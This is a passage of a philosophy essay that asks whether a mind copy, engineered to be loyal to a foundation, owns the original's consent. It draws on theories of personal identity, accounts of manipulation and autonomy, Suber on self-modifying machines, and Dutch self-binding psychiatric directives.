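Parfit accepted the non-branching theory but thought identity was not what mattered. In Noonan's reconstruction, Parfit asks us to imagine that we are about to divide and could prevent it by having one hemisphere destroyed. On the non-branching theory, this would save our lives. Yet it would be irrational to think we had gained anything, because the person with the remaining hemisphere would be no better off for the loss of the other. So what we care about in survival must be psychological continuity, which division preserves. On this view, the copy did not make Monday's decision but may still be related to it in the way that matters. Karpus and Strasser start from Parfit's work to ask when a digital replica could count as an extension of someone's personhood.

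David Lewis tried to keep both identity and continuity. He thought that fission involves two persons from the beginning, who share all their stages before the split. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to two roads that share a stretch and then fork. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, also applies the view to copying. He imagines an insurance scheme, borrowed from a novel by Justin Leiber, that records people's minds from time to time and plays the latest recording into a fresh body if they die. The fission occurs when the recording is made, although one of the two persons may go on living in the old body for a while. By the same reasoning, the person who wakes up as the archive's copy already existed on Monday and made the decision.

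But Lewis also held that the shared stage does the thinking for both persons and cannot want different things on behalf of each. Before the split, therefore, neither can have a selfish wish such as "let me survive". They can only wish "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". Monday's decision must likewise be an agreement between the two persons that one of them would be devoted to the foundation. Neither could have thought "I will be the one", though the person who turned out to be the copy did agree that one of them would be.

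*All the World's a Stage* contrasts Lewis's theory with a related one that identifies persons with the momentary stages themselves. A present stage was a child if it has the right link to an earlier stage that was a child. Both the original and the copy have such a link to Monday's stage, so each can truthfully say that it decided, and the original has no better claim to this than the copy.

Mark Walker allows branching by distinguishing types from tokens. *Hamlet* is one play, the type, with many printed copies, the tokens. According to Walker, the psychological theory is right about which type a person belongs to, and the bodily theory is right about tokens. The person who steps out of the scanner on Earth is therefore the same type and the same token as the person who stepped in, while the replica on Mars is only the same type. Walker uses this to explain why the person on Earth has the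 stronger claim to be the traveller. The explanation fits the archive, but it does not settle whether a decision belongs to the type, as the five acts belong to *Hamlet*, or only to a token, as a reader's scribbled note belongs to one copy.

On bodily views, only the original made the decision, because the copy did not exist yet. Walker tries to weaken the appeal of these views by imagining that aliens replace our bodies with exact duplicates every night as we sleep, to protect us from radiation. He expects that most people who learned this would go on looking after their children, even though their own bodies were new that morning. He is probably right, but his example leaves no original behind. If people woke up to find yesterday's bodies still in the bed, they would be much less sure whether the children were the original's or the duplicate's.

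*Asymmetric Personal Identity* suggests that identity may hold in only one direction across time. Daytime Mitty leads a dull suburban life and does not know that at night there is a Nighttime Mitty, who fights crime. It seems true that Nighttime Mitty was Daytime Mitty, but false that Daytime Mitty will be Nighttime Mitty. Copying might work the same way. If the original decided on Monday to be copied, the copy could truthfully say "I decided", yet the original would also have been right to think on Monday, "This will happen to someone else." This is awkward for anyone who wants the decision to count as the copy's consent.

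### Remembering without having done it

In ordinary speech, a person can remember making a decision only if she made it. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker introduced quasi-memory to avoid this assumption. Someone quasi-remembers an act if she seems to remember it from the inside, somebody performed it, and her apparent memory comes from that act in the right way. Ordinary memories are the quasi-memories people have of their own acts. The archive's copy quasi-remembers Monday's decision, whether or not it is the mind that made it.

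Quasi-memory requires the right kind of cause, and Pummer shows why with another version of the story, in which Angela commits murder while Barbara innocently watches a sunset. Someone then uses a ray to give Barbara memories and attitudes indistinguishable from Angela's. Pummer finds it hard to accept that Barbara now deserves any punishment, because her memory of the murder came from a ray. Lefty, by contrast, has his memory of a murder because he is the continuer of someone who committed one.

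Copying a mind looks a little like both Barbara's case and Lefty's. A machine reads one mind and writes what it has read somewhere else, much as the ray does. But the ray overwrote only part of the life Barbara already had, whereas the copy's entire psychology comes from the original, as Lefty's comes from the killer. If that difference is what matters, the copy is closer to Lefty.

A mind can also own only part of what it remembers. In one version of the case, Barbara has committed an impulsive murder, and the ray gives her false memories of having planned it. Pummer thinks she deserves fifteen years for the murder and nothing extra for the planning. We can treat the copy the same way. Suppose the engineers who install its devotion to the foundation also alter its memory, so that it recalls signing the papers enthusiastically when the original signed indifferently. The copy would quasi-remember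 the signing, but its memory of the enthusiasm would be false, like Barbara's memory of planning.

### Responsibility without identity

John Locke thought that responsibility depends on being the same person, which in turn depends on consciousness of what one did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* reports that he asked how punishing someone for acts she cannot remember would differ from her "being created miserable". A copy that did not make Monday's decision, and suffers for its loyalty, is much like the person Locke describes, because it was created that way.

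Monton (2014) argues in *Morality Grounds Personal Identity* that objective facts about moral responsibility determine whether someone has survived, whereas many philosophers settle identity before responsibility. On his account, two temporal parts belong to the same person if a chain of responsibility connects them, with each part responsible for something an earlier part did. We would then not need to solve the metaphysics of copying before assigning responsibility. But this assumes that the facts about responsibility all support the same conclusion about identity. If a copy inherited the original's guilt but not its consent, Monton would need to explain which of the two determines who the copy is.

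Walker also starts from morality, but he is more interested in what rules a society should adopt. He imagines that McCoy, who believes he would survive replication, wants to kill Hatfield. If the law adopted the bodily view, McCoy could commit the murder and then step into a replicating machine that destroys his body. Legally, he would have committed murder and then suicide, and his replica would be a new person, innocent of the murder. In another of Walker's examples, a philosopher bombs a conference, goes through the replicator and applies for the vacant jobs. Walker thinks the law should treat replicas as survivors to remove such incentives. In *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020), he extends the argument to cases with several duplicates, and rejects Lewis's account of overlapping persons in favour of one based on types and tokens.

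Even people who share Walker's worry about punishment have objected to his theory. Nekhaev (*Punishing (Not)Innocent Persons?*, 2023) objects to treating persons as abstract entities. He models the guilt of duplicates on the law of agency, which governs when one party's acts bind another, so a person can be guilty without being identical to the one who committed the crime. Kochnev (*Punish no clone*, 2023) proposes an alternative based on Parfit, and Mertsalov (*In defence of the standard psychological theory*, 2023) thinks the standard theory could already handle these cases.

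Effingham (2022), in *Fission theories of Original Guilt*, shows that many theories allow guilt to pass to every product of a division. Lewis's and Walker's theories do, as does the stage theory if responsibility follows the links between stages. So does a less familiar theory that treats the products of fission as one person in several places, like a time traveller who meets himself. Effingham applies this to original guilt. If Adam divided into billions of people after eating the forbidden fruit, each of us might be guilty of eating it. He needs such an account because he finds it very plausible that a person can be guilty of an act only if she could have prevented it. A copy that is a new person could not have prevented anything the original did before the division. On that principle it bears no guilt for those acts, and it would be strange if it still got credit for what the original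 chose.

*Time slice agency and moral responsibility* goes furthest in separating responsibility from identity. Sebo supposes, for the sake of argument, that each agent lasts only a few seconds, so that a human being is a series of agents, much like a series of presidential administrations. Nobody is then directly to blame for anything in the past, but present agents can still be complicit in a project if they share the intention behind it. They can also be open to criticism for having the same character as the agent who acted, just as a man who drove home drunk and arrived safely is open to criticism when his identical twin does the same and kills a child. Finally, they can be liable, meaning that they ought to answer for what others did, because they have taken on that role or have benefited. A president may owe an apology for a war she would never have started, and an heir may have to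 give up money that his parents made from drugs.

Most of this applies directly to the copy. It has the original's character, so if the original decided carelessly or callously, the copy has reason to worry about itself. When it takes up the cataloguing on Tuesday, it joins a project the original began and becomes complicit from then on in the ordinary way. Sebo's relations explain how an agent becomes answerable for something, but none of them makes another agent's permission the copy's own. Complicity comes closest, but it depends on what the copy does after waking. Sebo also allows that a present self can break with its predecessors, as a maverick president might, and so stop being complicit in what they did.

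### Ross's coin toss, and the reply

In *Divided we fall*, Ross (2014) thinks that no theory of identity can reconcile fission with everyday ethics. Noonan's reply defends Lewis's view against two of Ross's arguments. Ross imagines Clive, who has known nothing but torture and must choose between two operations. One replaces a hemisphere, and the person who emerges suffers ten more years of torture. The other divides him into two people, and a coin toss decides which one suffers ten more years and which suffers nine. The division seems no better for Clive, since it only adds another tortured life. But Ross argues that, on Lewis's view, each person can expect nine and a half more years of torture after the division instead of ten, so anyone who cares about his own future has a reason to choose the division.

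Noonan answers that, if the division goes ahead, Clive is already two people who share their thoughts. They know that one of them will get ten years and the other nine, but neither can yet ask which one he will be, so neither can expect nine and a half years.

Ross's other argument is about the man with the left hemisphere. Suppose he gets nine years, but would have got ten if the surgeons had kept only the right hemisphere. Ross finds it absurd for him to be glad of the division afterwards. Noonan disagrees, because he thinks the man would still have existed in that case, as the owner of the right hemisphere. In his view, once the man can think about himself separately, he has good reason to prefer nine years to ten, even though nobody had that reason before the operation.

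If Noonan is right, some reasons become available only after a split, and this can work against a person too. On Tuesday the copy may think, "If we had not done this, I would still be cataloguing recordings and would owe the foundation nothing." On Lewis's view, the copy shared in Monday's deliberation, but however thorough that deliberation was, nobody could have weighed that thought in the first person singular.

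### Guilt, debt, promise and consent

The answer about guilt need not apply to everything else a copy might inherit from the original. Pummer suspects that debts are different, because luck can reduce them. A creditor may forgive a debt on a whim, or a stranger may take it over, and being one of several people produced by a division could be another piece of luck. If a debtor divides into several people, each might therefore owe an equal fraction of the debt, although Pummer rejects dividing punishment this way. When copying leaves the original in place, the creditor can still seek payment from the original, and would receive an undeserved windfall if the copy also had to pay the full sum.

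A promise, like a debt, has to be met only once. If the original promised a linguist a transcript by Friday, she is entitled to one transcript, and once either mind supplies it, the other has nothing left to do. She can also release them both. Perhaps the copy should step in if the original breaks down, particularly if the copy has the only notes. But the reason would be the linguist's claim, which matters even if the copy did not make the promise.

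Guilt, debts and promises give other people claims against a person, and they would lose those claims if a new mind could escape them just by being created. Consent is different because it is a permission. It matters because it protects the person who gives it, by letting them decide what happens to them. If the original's consent passes to the copy, the copy loses that protection, and the original and the foundation benefit.

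Memory loss seems to affect blame and autonomy differently. Effingham describes Shannon, who commits a terrible crime and pays a surgeon to erase her memories so that she can live free of guilt. He thinks it natural to hold the resulting woman responsible, unless one believes that being the same person depends on psychological continuity. Suppose the copy wakes up devoted to the foundation but with no memory of Monday, and an engineer shows it the consent form. Few people would think the form settled whether the copy's devotion was autonomous, even if they thought Shannon had no excuse.

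Nobody should be able to escape guilt by being copied, which is a good reason to pass guilt on to copies. The same concern about evasion is a reason not to pass on consent. Suppose McCoy owes a mining company ten years of miserable work. He copies himself, goes home and sends the copy to the mine. When the copy protests, McCoy replies that it remembers agreeing. If consent legally passed to copies automatically, everyone with an unpleasant obligation would have a reason to do the same. Walker recommends choosing public rules about identity for their effects on society, and by that standard this would be a bad rule. Sebo's remarks about benefit also count against it, because if those who profit from an arrangement owe something to those who suffer from it, the original owes something to the copy.

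Even the reason for passing guilt on to a copy is weaker when the original still exists. But some of it remains, because a killer who regarded his copy as himself might happily leave the original in prison and look forward to the copy's freedom, and the law would have reason to prevent that.

Refusing to pass on the original's consent to a copy would also let somebody cheat in at least one case, a fair lottery. Suppose a mind decides that after the copying a coin toss will determine which of the two does the tedious work, and the copy loses. The copy would have held the original to the deal if it had won, so it looks like a bad loser when it claims to be a new person who never agreed to anything. This parallels the killer who tries to escape through a replicator, but only because the burden could have fallen on either the original or the copy. In the archive's case, the original decided beforehand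 that the copy would carry the added devotion.

Another reason to treat the original's consent as binding on a copy is that others may have relied on it. The foundation may have bought machines because the original agreed, but its complaint is against the original, which it dealt with. The law of agency, which Nekhaev applies to guilt, also gives the foundation little help. In *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), an English court held that a hotel company could not ratify a purchase of wine that its promoters had made before the company existed, and the promoters had to pay for the wine themselves. If the archive's copy is a new person, it is in the same position as the company. It can make a new agreement with the foundation, and until it does, the original is answerable for the one made on Monday.

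### Did the copy choose?

The best argument that the copy did choose adapts Pummer's. Suppose the copying had destroyed the original, so that only the copy woke up. On a psychological theory, the copy would then be the person who decided on Monday, and the decision would be its own. Now suppose the original survives on another machine. The copy is the same as before, and its psychology descends from Monday's deliberation in the same way. If the mere existence of someone elsewhere cannot affect whether Lefty deserves punishment, it is hard to see how it could affect whether the copy chose.

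This argument has the advantage of not relying on deterrence, which could justify treating a replica as guilty but could never make a value the replica's own. It also fits the copy's experience, since disowning a decision it remembers weighing would feel false to it. And a copy that takes pride in ten years of cataloguing and expects colleagues to go on trusting it seems inconsistent if it disclaims only what happened on Monday.

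The best objection is that in the archive, the original has a better claim than the copy to be the one who decided. The original made the decision, is still there, and is enjoying the results. Nobody had a better claim than Lefty to be the killer, which is why it was absurd for him to plead that someone else did it. Anyone who holds a bodily view will reject the first step of the argument anyway, because on that view the copy would have been a new person even if the original had been destroyed.

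The original's survival may also change what was chosen. If copying destroyed the original, the mind that decided to become devoted to the foundation would be giving up its own old life. If the original survives, it keeps that life and the copy gets the devotion. Irrelevance of Others is plausible for punishment because the murder is the same whether or not Righty wakes up. But the decision on Monday differs between the two cases, because if the original survives, the decision divides benefits and burdens between two minds.

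Pummer describes someone about to divide who intends Lefty to rob a bank and Righty to give money to charity. He suggests that Righty might deserve punishment for the intention to rob, as the continuer of the person who formed it, but not for the robbery itself. Likewise, if the original was wrong to give its copy a burdensome devotion, a copy that inherits the choice might also inherit the blame, and so be partly at fault for its own mistreatment. People do sometimes wrong themselves, and Lewis could accept this result, but most of us would find it strange to tell a newly created mind that it was partly to blame for how it was made.

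Colleagues can go on trusting the copy without inconsistency, because the original's record is also evidence about the copy, but the copy may have to give up some of its pride.

On these arguments, the carried-over love of the archive has a stronger claim to be the copy's own than the added devotion to the foundation. The love of the archive grew through years of work and reflection, and it would have been the same without Monday's decision. For it to be the copy's own, the copy must inherit that history, which psychological continuity may well secure, but no consent is needed. The added devotion has no such history. Only Monday's decision could connect it to the copy's own judgment, and the copy has more reason to disown that decision than any other part of the past, because it favoured the original at the copy's expense.

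## A researcher who makes herself an addict: choosing a desire and being able to drop it

Even if the copy did make Monday's decision, and so chose its devotion to the foundation for itself, that devotion might not be autonomous on Tuesday or a year later. People sometimes choose desires that they cannot later get rid of, and *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) describes someone who does so on purpose.

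Alice, a specialist in addiction, decides after careful reflection to make herself a heroin addict so that she can experience certain effects at first hand. She works at developing an irresistible desire for the drug. Later she realises that the experiment is more dangerous than she had thought and rationally judges that it would be best to get rid of the desire at once, but by then the addiction is too strong for her to do so.

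Mele distinguishes between developing a desire autonomously, continuing to possess it autonomously, and autonomously governing its influence on what one does. Alice plausibly developed her desire autonomously, since nobody tricked or forced her. But she does not continue to possess it autonomously, because she would drop it if she governed herself in this respect. She also does not govern its influence on what she does, since she takes the drug while judging that she should not.

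A locked loyalty could put the copy in her position. Suppose the foundation starts selling the recordings to advertisers, and the copy concludes that it would be better off without its devotion. It can't lose that devotion, because the engineers have made it permanent.

### Christman's three conditions

On the theory in *Autonomy and Personal History*, which Mele was criticising, a person is autonomous relative to a desire if three things are true:

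1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she attended to how it was developing, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it.
2. Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

Alice meets all three conditions, and because they concern only how her desire developed, it counts as autonomous whatever happens later. Using the philosopher Richard Arneson's term, Weimer calls this a "global" measure of autonomy, on which an attitude that someone developed autonomously stays autonomous for as long as it exists. On an "aggregative" measure, the person must also be maintaining it autonomously now. If the original chose carefully and the choice belongs to the copy, the copy's loyalty is autonomous on a global measure for as long as it lasts. An aggregative measure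 also requires the copy to have some continuing control of its own.

Christman's first condition is hard to apply if the copy is a new person. The copy was not there to attend to the development of its loyalty, so we have to ask whether it would have resisted if it had been. If we imagine the original's mind looking on, it approves. If we imagine the copy as it is on Tuesday, it is already devoted and will probably approve too. We would need to know what the copy thought before it was devoted, but the copy never existed without the devotion.

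Christman told Mele in correspondence that he wanted to require rationality in the present as well. Mele called this a promising step, but it does not help with Alice, who is thinking clearly but whose judgment has no effect. In *Defending Historical Autonomy*, his published reply, Christman (1993) extended the theory from desires to values, character traits and other psychological states, which makes it easier to apply to loyalty. He also admitted two remaining problems. What someone would have done if she had reflected may depend on irrelevant accidents, and she may feel differently about a trait than about the way she got it. Christman says he might love being able to play the piano but hate his crotchety old teacher's methods. The copy might likewise love the foundation but hate what the engineers did.

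### When a value is compelled

In a later book, Mele argued that an agent does not possess a value autonomously if she is compelled to have it. As Weimer sets out the account, an agent is compelled to have a value if all of the following are true:

1. She came to have it in a way that bypassed her capacities for control over her mental life.
2. Because of the bypassing, she is practically unable to shed it.
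3. She did not arrange or perform the bypassing herself.
4. She does not have, and never had, other attitudes that would support her identifying with the value. Attitudes that she cannot shed and that came from bypassing she did not ask for do not count as support.

A person is practically unable to shed a value when her psychology prevents her from bringing about the conditions under which she could drop it, and those conditions won't arise in some other way. Bypassing on its own is common and often harmless. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* points out that many everyday influences may change people's attitudes through bypassing.

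Under the second clause of Mele's account, a loyalty the copy can drop is not compelled. Whether a locked loyalty is compelled depends largely on the third clause. In Weimer's paraphrase, the bypassing is irrelevant if it was "itself arranged or performed by the agent". If original and copy are one agent, that agent arranged the engineers' work, and the loyalty is not compelled. If they are two, someone other than the copy arranged it. The original is then like the dean who had Beth brainwashed into loving philosophy, since it had engineers give another mind a value that suited its own purposes. So we can't use the account to decide whether a locked loyalty is compelled until we know how many agents there are, and theories of identity disagree about that.

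De Marco (2021), in *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives, bypassing, and free action*, considers a simple principle about attitudes that the agent "neither arranged nor consented to", whose exemption would also cover a patient who merely agrees to what her doctor suggests. He also quotes a stricter formula from Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel, which requires the agent to have arranged the intervention and foreseen the results. The original arranged the edit and consented to it, though it may not have foreseen that a devoted copy would delete recordings. If the copy is a new person, it did not arrange the edit, consent to it or foresee its results.

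Under the fourth clause, a copy that is a new person might still not count as compelled. The copy loves the archive, and the foundation pays for the archive's machines, so this love may support its identifying with a devotion to the foundation. If the copy can shed its love of the archive, the clause allows that love to count. Engineers could therefore avoid compelling a copy by choosing loyalties that fit the rest of its character, but the copy would be no freer to leave.

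The first clause is harder to apply, because a copy that is a new person has no capacities to bypass until it wakes. Suppose the engineers wake the copy for a minute, pause it, add the loyalty and restart it. Then the edit does bypass the copy's own capacities. It would be very odd if the engineers could avoid compelling the copy just by adding the same loyalty a minute earlier, before it woke.

Weimer's summary of the idea behind Mele's account suggests one way to avoid this result. On that summary, an attitude is in no way a person's own if she could play no role in bringing it about and cannot now shed it. A mind that did not yet exist could play no role in bringing about its attitudes, so it would no longer matter when the edit was made. But the same reasoning would count against everything else the copy woke up with and cannot shed, except what the fourth clause exempted.

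### Loyalty that stops the copy from questioning it

Weimer notices that Mele's developed account does not count Alice's desire as compelled, because she produced it by using her capacities for self-control. He finds this result unacceptable and expects Mele to agree, since Mele uses the same case to show that autonomous development is not enough.

People can autonomously possess values they cannot shed, such as Martin Luther's commitment to reform on the day he said he could do no other, or a devoted father's love for his children. In 1993 Mele proposed a test that allows for such cases. An agent possesses a desire autonomously only if she can shed it or does not rationally judge it best to shed it. Luther and the father pass because they have no wish to change. Alice and the copy that has turned against the foundation both fail.

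Suppose the engineers respond to this copy by designing a new one that forgets any criticism of the foundation before it can finish the thought. The new copy cannot shed its loyalty either, but it passes Mele's test because the engineers have taken away more of its control, leaving it unable to judge that it should shed that loyalty.

Weimer raises the same problem with a second heroin addict. She has exceptional willpower and access to rehabilitation, so she could quit if she judged it best. But she never makes that judgment, because her addiction keeps her thinking about the next dose. If she tried to reflect, she would lose concentration or convince herself that she had everything under control. She therefore passes Mele's test even though she is as stuck as Alice.

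Weimer therefore combines Mele's test with an idea of Arneson's. On his condition, an agent maintains an attitude autonomously only if:

1. she is disposed and able to review it critically and rationally if disturbing or unexpected evidence shows a need for this; and
2. she can shed it if the review leads her to judge rationally that shedding it would be best.

The copy that cannot finish a critical thought fails the first part, and the one that wants to leave but is unable to fails the second. Neither part requires constant self-examination. A copy could catalogue recordings for years without thinking about its loyalty and remain autonomous, so long as it would do so if something went badly wrong.

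Luther can meet this condition too, but only if his conviction could respond to evidence. Weimer imagines that on the evening before his famous speech, someone shows Luther reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the biblical passages he relied on. If Luther could not take this in, we would start to doubt that he governed himself. The father might face a similar test. In Mele's example, CIA agents promise him that his children will flourish if he uproots his love for them, and threaten to destroy their lives if he does not. If he cannot see that this gives him a reason to try, the love controls him.

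Arneson's version of the first part would have given the original more influence. He lets agents decide in advance how much contrary evidence will make them reconsider. The original might have decided on Monday that its copy would review its loyalty only if the archive's director asked. Weimer objects by imagining that Alice resolves to reconsider her addiction only if her husband asks her to. Learning that heroin is more dangerous than she thought gives her no direct reason to revise that arrangement, because she has learned nothing about her husband's judgment, but it obviously gives her a reason to reconsider the addiction. Similarly, if the foundation sells the recordings, the copy has a reason to reconsider its loyalty whether or not the director asks.

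The original's thinking can still save the copy some effort. Weimer holds that people can dismiss evidence without further thought if they considered it when they formed the value. Luther did not have to reconsider his views each time he met an argument for indulgences that he had already rejected. If the original foresaw on Monday that the foundation might suppress a few recordings, and accepted this, a copy that is the same agent does not need to think it through again when it happens. If the copy is a new person, it can consult the original's reasoning, but it has not yet considered the evidence itself.

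Weimer also considers a weaker condition, that the agent has not neglected any evidence that called for review. A locked copy could meet it for centuries if the foundation behaved well. Weimer rejects this condition because he thinks an autonomous agent is disposed to respond to important changes, even if none occur. This seems right for the copy, because otherwise its autonomy would depend on the foundation's good behaviour, which it cannot control.

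Even if the copies could drop their loyalty, that would not be enough to make it autonomous. Weimer allows that a brainwashed person might meet both parts of his condition, and assumes that a historical theory would still count the way she got her values against her autonomy.

### A copy that does not mind

Christman later replaced his original conditions with a test of alienation. An agent is autonomous with respect to an attitude only if she would not feel alienated from it after reflecting on it critically and at length, in light of an adequate description of how she came to have it. Weimer objects that the agent's present psychology determines her response, so a manipulator who can shape her psychology can also shape her response.

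De Marco (2019), in *Brain Interventions, Moral Responsibility, and Control over One's Mental Life*, develops a similar objection to Daniel Sharp and David Wasserman, who adapted Christman's test to moral responsibility. In their example, a surgeon secretly turns a generous woman named Jane into a miser who approves of being one. If she learned about the operation, she might well be alienated from her new character. The surgeon could prevent this by making her unable to repudiate her miserliness whatever she learned, but Sharp and Wasserman reply that she would then no longer be competent to reflect. So De Marco imagines Sadie, whose surgeon also makes her a miser but leaves her able to repudiate her miserliness, and only weakens her dislike of being changed in this way. She might resent the operation, but she would not be alienated from the result. She passes the test, yet she still does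 not seem fully responsible for her miserly actions.

The copy with added loyalty is likely to pass for a different reason. It does not mind the editing because the original did not mind it, and nobody tampered with that attitude. This makes its answer more trustworthy than Sadie's. But the copy is already devoted to the foundation when it considers whether it minds that devotion.

Christman's requirement of an adequate description raises a further difficulty. The copy may be content to think, "I had myself made loyal," but feel differently if it thinks, "Somebody with my memories had me made loyal so that his funding would continue." Both sentences describe the same events. Christman's test cannot settle whether the copy made the decision, because we would already have to know that to tell which description is adequate.

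### Consent and bypassing

The copy's case may involve less bypassing than it seems to. De Marco suggests that if a person knows about an intervention beforehand and consents to it, the attitudes it produces do not fully bypass her capacities for control. In *Nonconsensual neurocorrectives* he compares two offenders whose brains the state alters to make them less likely to reoffend. One has no say, while the other wants the treatment after discussing it with the authorities, and validly consents. The change may be just as great for both, and may leave them equally unable to commit serious crimes, but views that emphasise bypassing give no reason to think the second has become unfree.

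Consent does not transfer between people merely because they think alike. Suppose a woman agrees to let a hypnotist make her love exercise, but he mixes up his appointments and hypnotises her twin sister, who would have agreed for the same reasons. The sister's new enthusiasm has bypassed her, because she never agreed to it. Someone could argue that the copy's loyalty came by the second route, since a mind with exactly the copy's values and habits of reasoning considered the loyalty and approved it, but that similarity is not enough. If the original's consent counts as the copy's own, that is because the copy's psychology descends from the original's, and the resemblance adds nothing.

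The copy might also make the loyalty its own after waking. De Marco describes Judith, in whom manipulators implant only a powerful desire to punch her friend. She can assess this desire using her own values. If she decides that she does not want to change it, he suggests, she can act on it freely. If she decides that she should change it, she does not act on it freely as long as she still thinks so and has had no chance to change it or learn to resist it. People whose whole outlook has changed are harder cases, because they use implanted values to assess implanted values.

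A copy with one added loyalty is closer to Judith. It has the original's honesty and love of languages, and can use them to judge the foundation. If it is a new person, it acquired these values along with the devotion, so it cannot appeal to values it held earlier. But its honesty does not depend on the devotion and could lead it to criticise the foundation, so it gives the copy most of what Judith's other values give her. Approval the copy reached this way would count for more than the approval it remembers from Monday, and the copy could reach it even if no one had ever consulted the original.

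The foundation may not want the copy to have this opportunity. De Marco points out that when a state alters offenders to prevent crime, it has an interest in making the changes hard to undo. A foundation that has paid for loyalty has the same interest.

Engineers can also alter a mind's loyalties without adding anything. *Historical Moral Responsibility and Manipulation via Deletion* (De Marco, 2021) describes Matt, who has worked hard to put his daughter before his selfish desires. One night, manipulators erase his parental values and leave everything else as it was. In the morning he takes out a loan for a new car instead of for her education. He seems no more responsible for this than someone with implanted values would be, even though he already had every attitude behind his decision. De Marco therefore proposes that theories of bypassing should consider changes in an attitude's strength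 relative to competing attitudes.

This is a problem for carried-over loyalty, which otherwise looks safe. The engineers could keep the copy's love of the archive but erase its concern for the privacy of the people on the recordings. The copy would then publish material the original would have withheld, motivated by a love they share. It might still be able to drop that love, but it would have lost one of its best reasons to do so.

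### A well-meaning king with dishonest advisers

An agent can develop and maintain a value autonomously and still have little control over what comes of it. Mele describes a king, George, who wants above all to do what is best for his kingdom. His advisers give him false reports so that he makes decisions that enrich them. Mele thinks George does not rule autonomously. A copy with a healthy love of the archive would be in the same position if the foundation controlled everything it read.

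Weimer disagrees about George because he thinks autonomy requires control over whether and how one pursues an aim, but not over whether one succeeds. A fourteenth-century alchemist who uses the best information he can get directs his own life, although he will never turn lead into gold. In Weimer's view, it is enough that an agent has access to information she could use to form a plan she rationally considers promising. Christman goes further and says that people who cannot carry out their plans are less free but no less autonomous.

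The comparison with the alchemist is only partly reassuring, because nobody was lying to him. Deception also reveals a gap in Weimer's condition for maintaining a value, which requires being disposed to review the value if disturbing evidence becomes available. If the foundation hides such evidence from a copy, the copy could have this disposition and never get the chance to use it.

### Machines that rewrite their own desires

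*Saving Machines From Themselves* (Suber 2002) makes the best case that a mind can design its own desires. The paper is about when others may stop an intelligent machine from editing its own code. Suber counts edits that someone else makes at the machine's request as self-modification, so it would not matter to him that the original mind employed engineers.

Suber describes what he calls "desire surfing". A machine wants A and edits itself to get it, but the edit also makes it want B. It edits itself again to get B and comes to want C. It may end up as something its earlier self would have found abhorrent. Suber thinks that if the machine consented to each step, we have lost much of our basis for condemning the result, and that outsiders should not interfere unless others are at risk. He says that plenty of sane adults are happy to have become people their younger selves would have deplored.

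Suber's argument is about interference, but it also bears on autonomy. If a machine competently decides on each change before undergoing it, it is hard to say at which step it stopped governing itself.

Consent has to come before the change. Suber remarks that if he made you vile and made you like it, you would consent afterwards, but he does not count that consent. If the copy is a new person, anything it later says in favour of its devotion does not count either. It can properly consent to any edits it makes from then on, but the devotion will influence those decisions. Suber similarly allows that if a machine acquired a desire only through amateur surgery on itself, under the influence of an earlier desire, we might regard the consents that follow from it as resting on mistake or coercion.

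Self-editing also changes what it means to be able to drop a desire. A human alcoholic usually knows roughly what to do but lacks the willpower. For a machine, Suber thinks, the hard part would be finding out which code to change, and changing it would then be almost clerical, so Alice would have been much better off as software. But a machine will make the edit only if its wish to be rid of a desire is stronger than the desire itself. If the wish is weaker, the machine may leave the desire alone or use the same tools to delete its doubts. So a copy with full access to its own code could remain devoted to the foundation against its better judgment, even though nobody had prevented it from changing.

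Suber also briefly considers a case in which Hal 1.0 tests a modification on a copy, Hal 1.1, and each version then wants to erase the other. Besides being murder, this would force "Hal" to be a version that it would rather not be. Suber says that whether this could be justified depends partly on whether a machine is morally the same as its copy. Mele makes an exception for bypassing that an agent arranges herself, and that exception depends on much the same question.

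Even if the original and the copy are the same agent, Suber's argument supports added loyalty only while the copy can keep changing. He opposes letting earlier competent decisions constrain later competent ones, because this would hinder development. A mind that has engineers lock its loyalty wants its earlier decision to constrain its later ones.

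## Patients who bind their later selves: Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

Suber was concerned with competent decisions, but some people with severe mental illness want to constrain decisions they expect to make when they are too ill to decide well. Suppose a teacher with bipolar disorder has had three manic episodes. Each time she hardly slept, spent her savings and told her doctors she had never felt better. Now that she is well, she signs a document asking clinicians to admit her to hospital and medicate her the next time an episode starts, even if she refuses.

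Psychiatrists call this a self-binding directive, or a Ulysses contract. Homer's Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths. He stopped his crew's ears with wax, had them tie him to the mast, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be let go. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, these directives differ from other psychiatric advance directives in that the patient agrees beforehand to involuntary admission or treatment and cannot revoke her agreement in the circumstances she wrote it for.

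On Monday the archive's original also asked other people to hold a later mind to its present choice. If the teacher's signature can justify treating her over her protests, perhaps the original's endorsement can likewise justify the copy's loyalty.

### How a directive works under Dutch law

The Netherlands has allowed self-binding directives since 2008, and since January 2020 has regulated them under a new Act on compulsory mental healthcare. Officiële Bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's service for official publications, gives the text with the changes of 2021 marked. Under that text, the teacher's directive would work as follows:

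1. The teacher must be at least sixteen and able to weigh her interests reasonably where her care is concerned. She and the clinician responsible for her care write the directive together. They state in which circumstances she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm, what care she accepts and for how long at most, when it must stop, how long the directive remains valid, and which relatives to contact.
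2. An independent doctor, or another approved expert, states in writing whether she is able to weigh her interests.
3. The teacher, the clinician and the institution's medical director sign the directive, and the director sends copies to the public prosecutor and others.
4. If the circumstances arise and she refuses care, a psychiatrist examines her. This psychiatrist must be independent of the institution and must not have treated her for at least a year. The prosecutor then decides whether to ask a court for authorisation.
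5. A judge hears the teacher, unless she is unable or unwilling to speak, and gives her lawyer a chance to respond. The judge has three working days to decide, compared with three weeks for an ordinary request.
6. A first authorisation can last no more than six months.

The teacher can change or revoke the directive at any time, but only by repeating the same procedure, including the statement about her ability to weigh her interests. This stops her from revoking it during an episode. It also seems to mean that she needs the clinicians' signatures to withdraw even when she is well, which is a little surprising in a document meant to strengthen her position.

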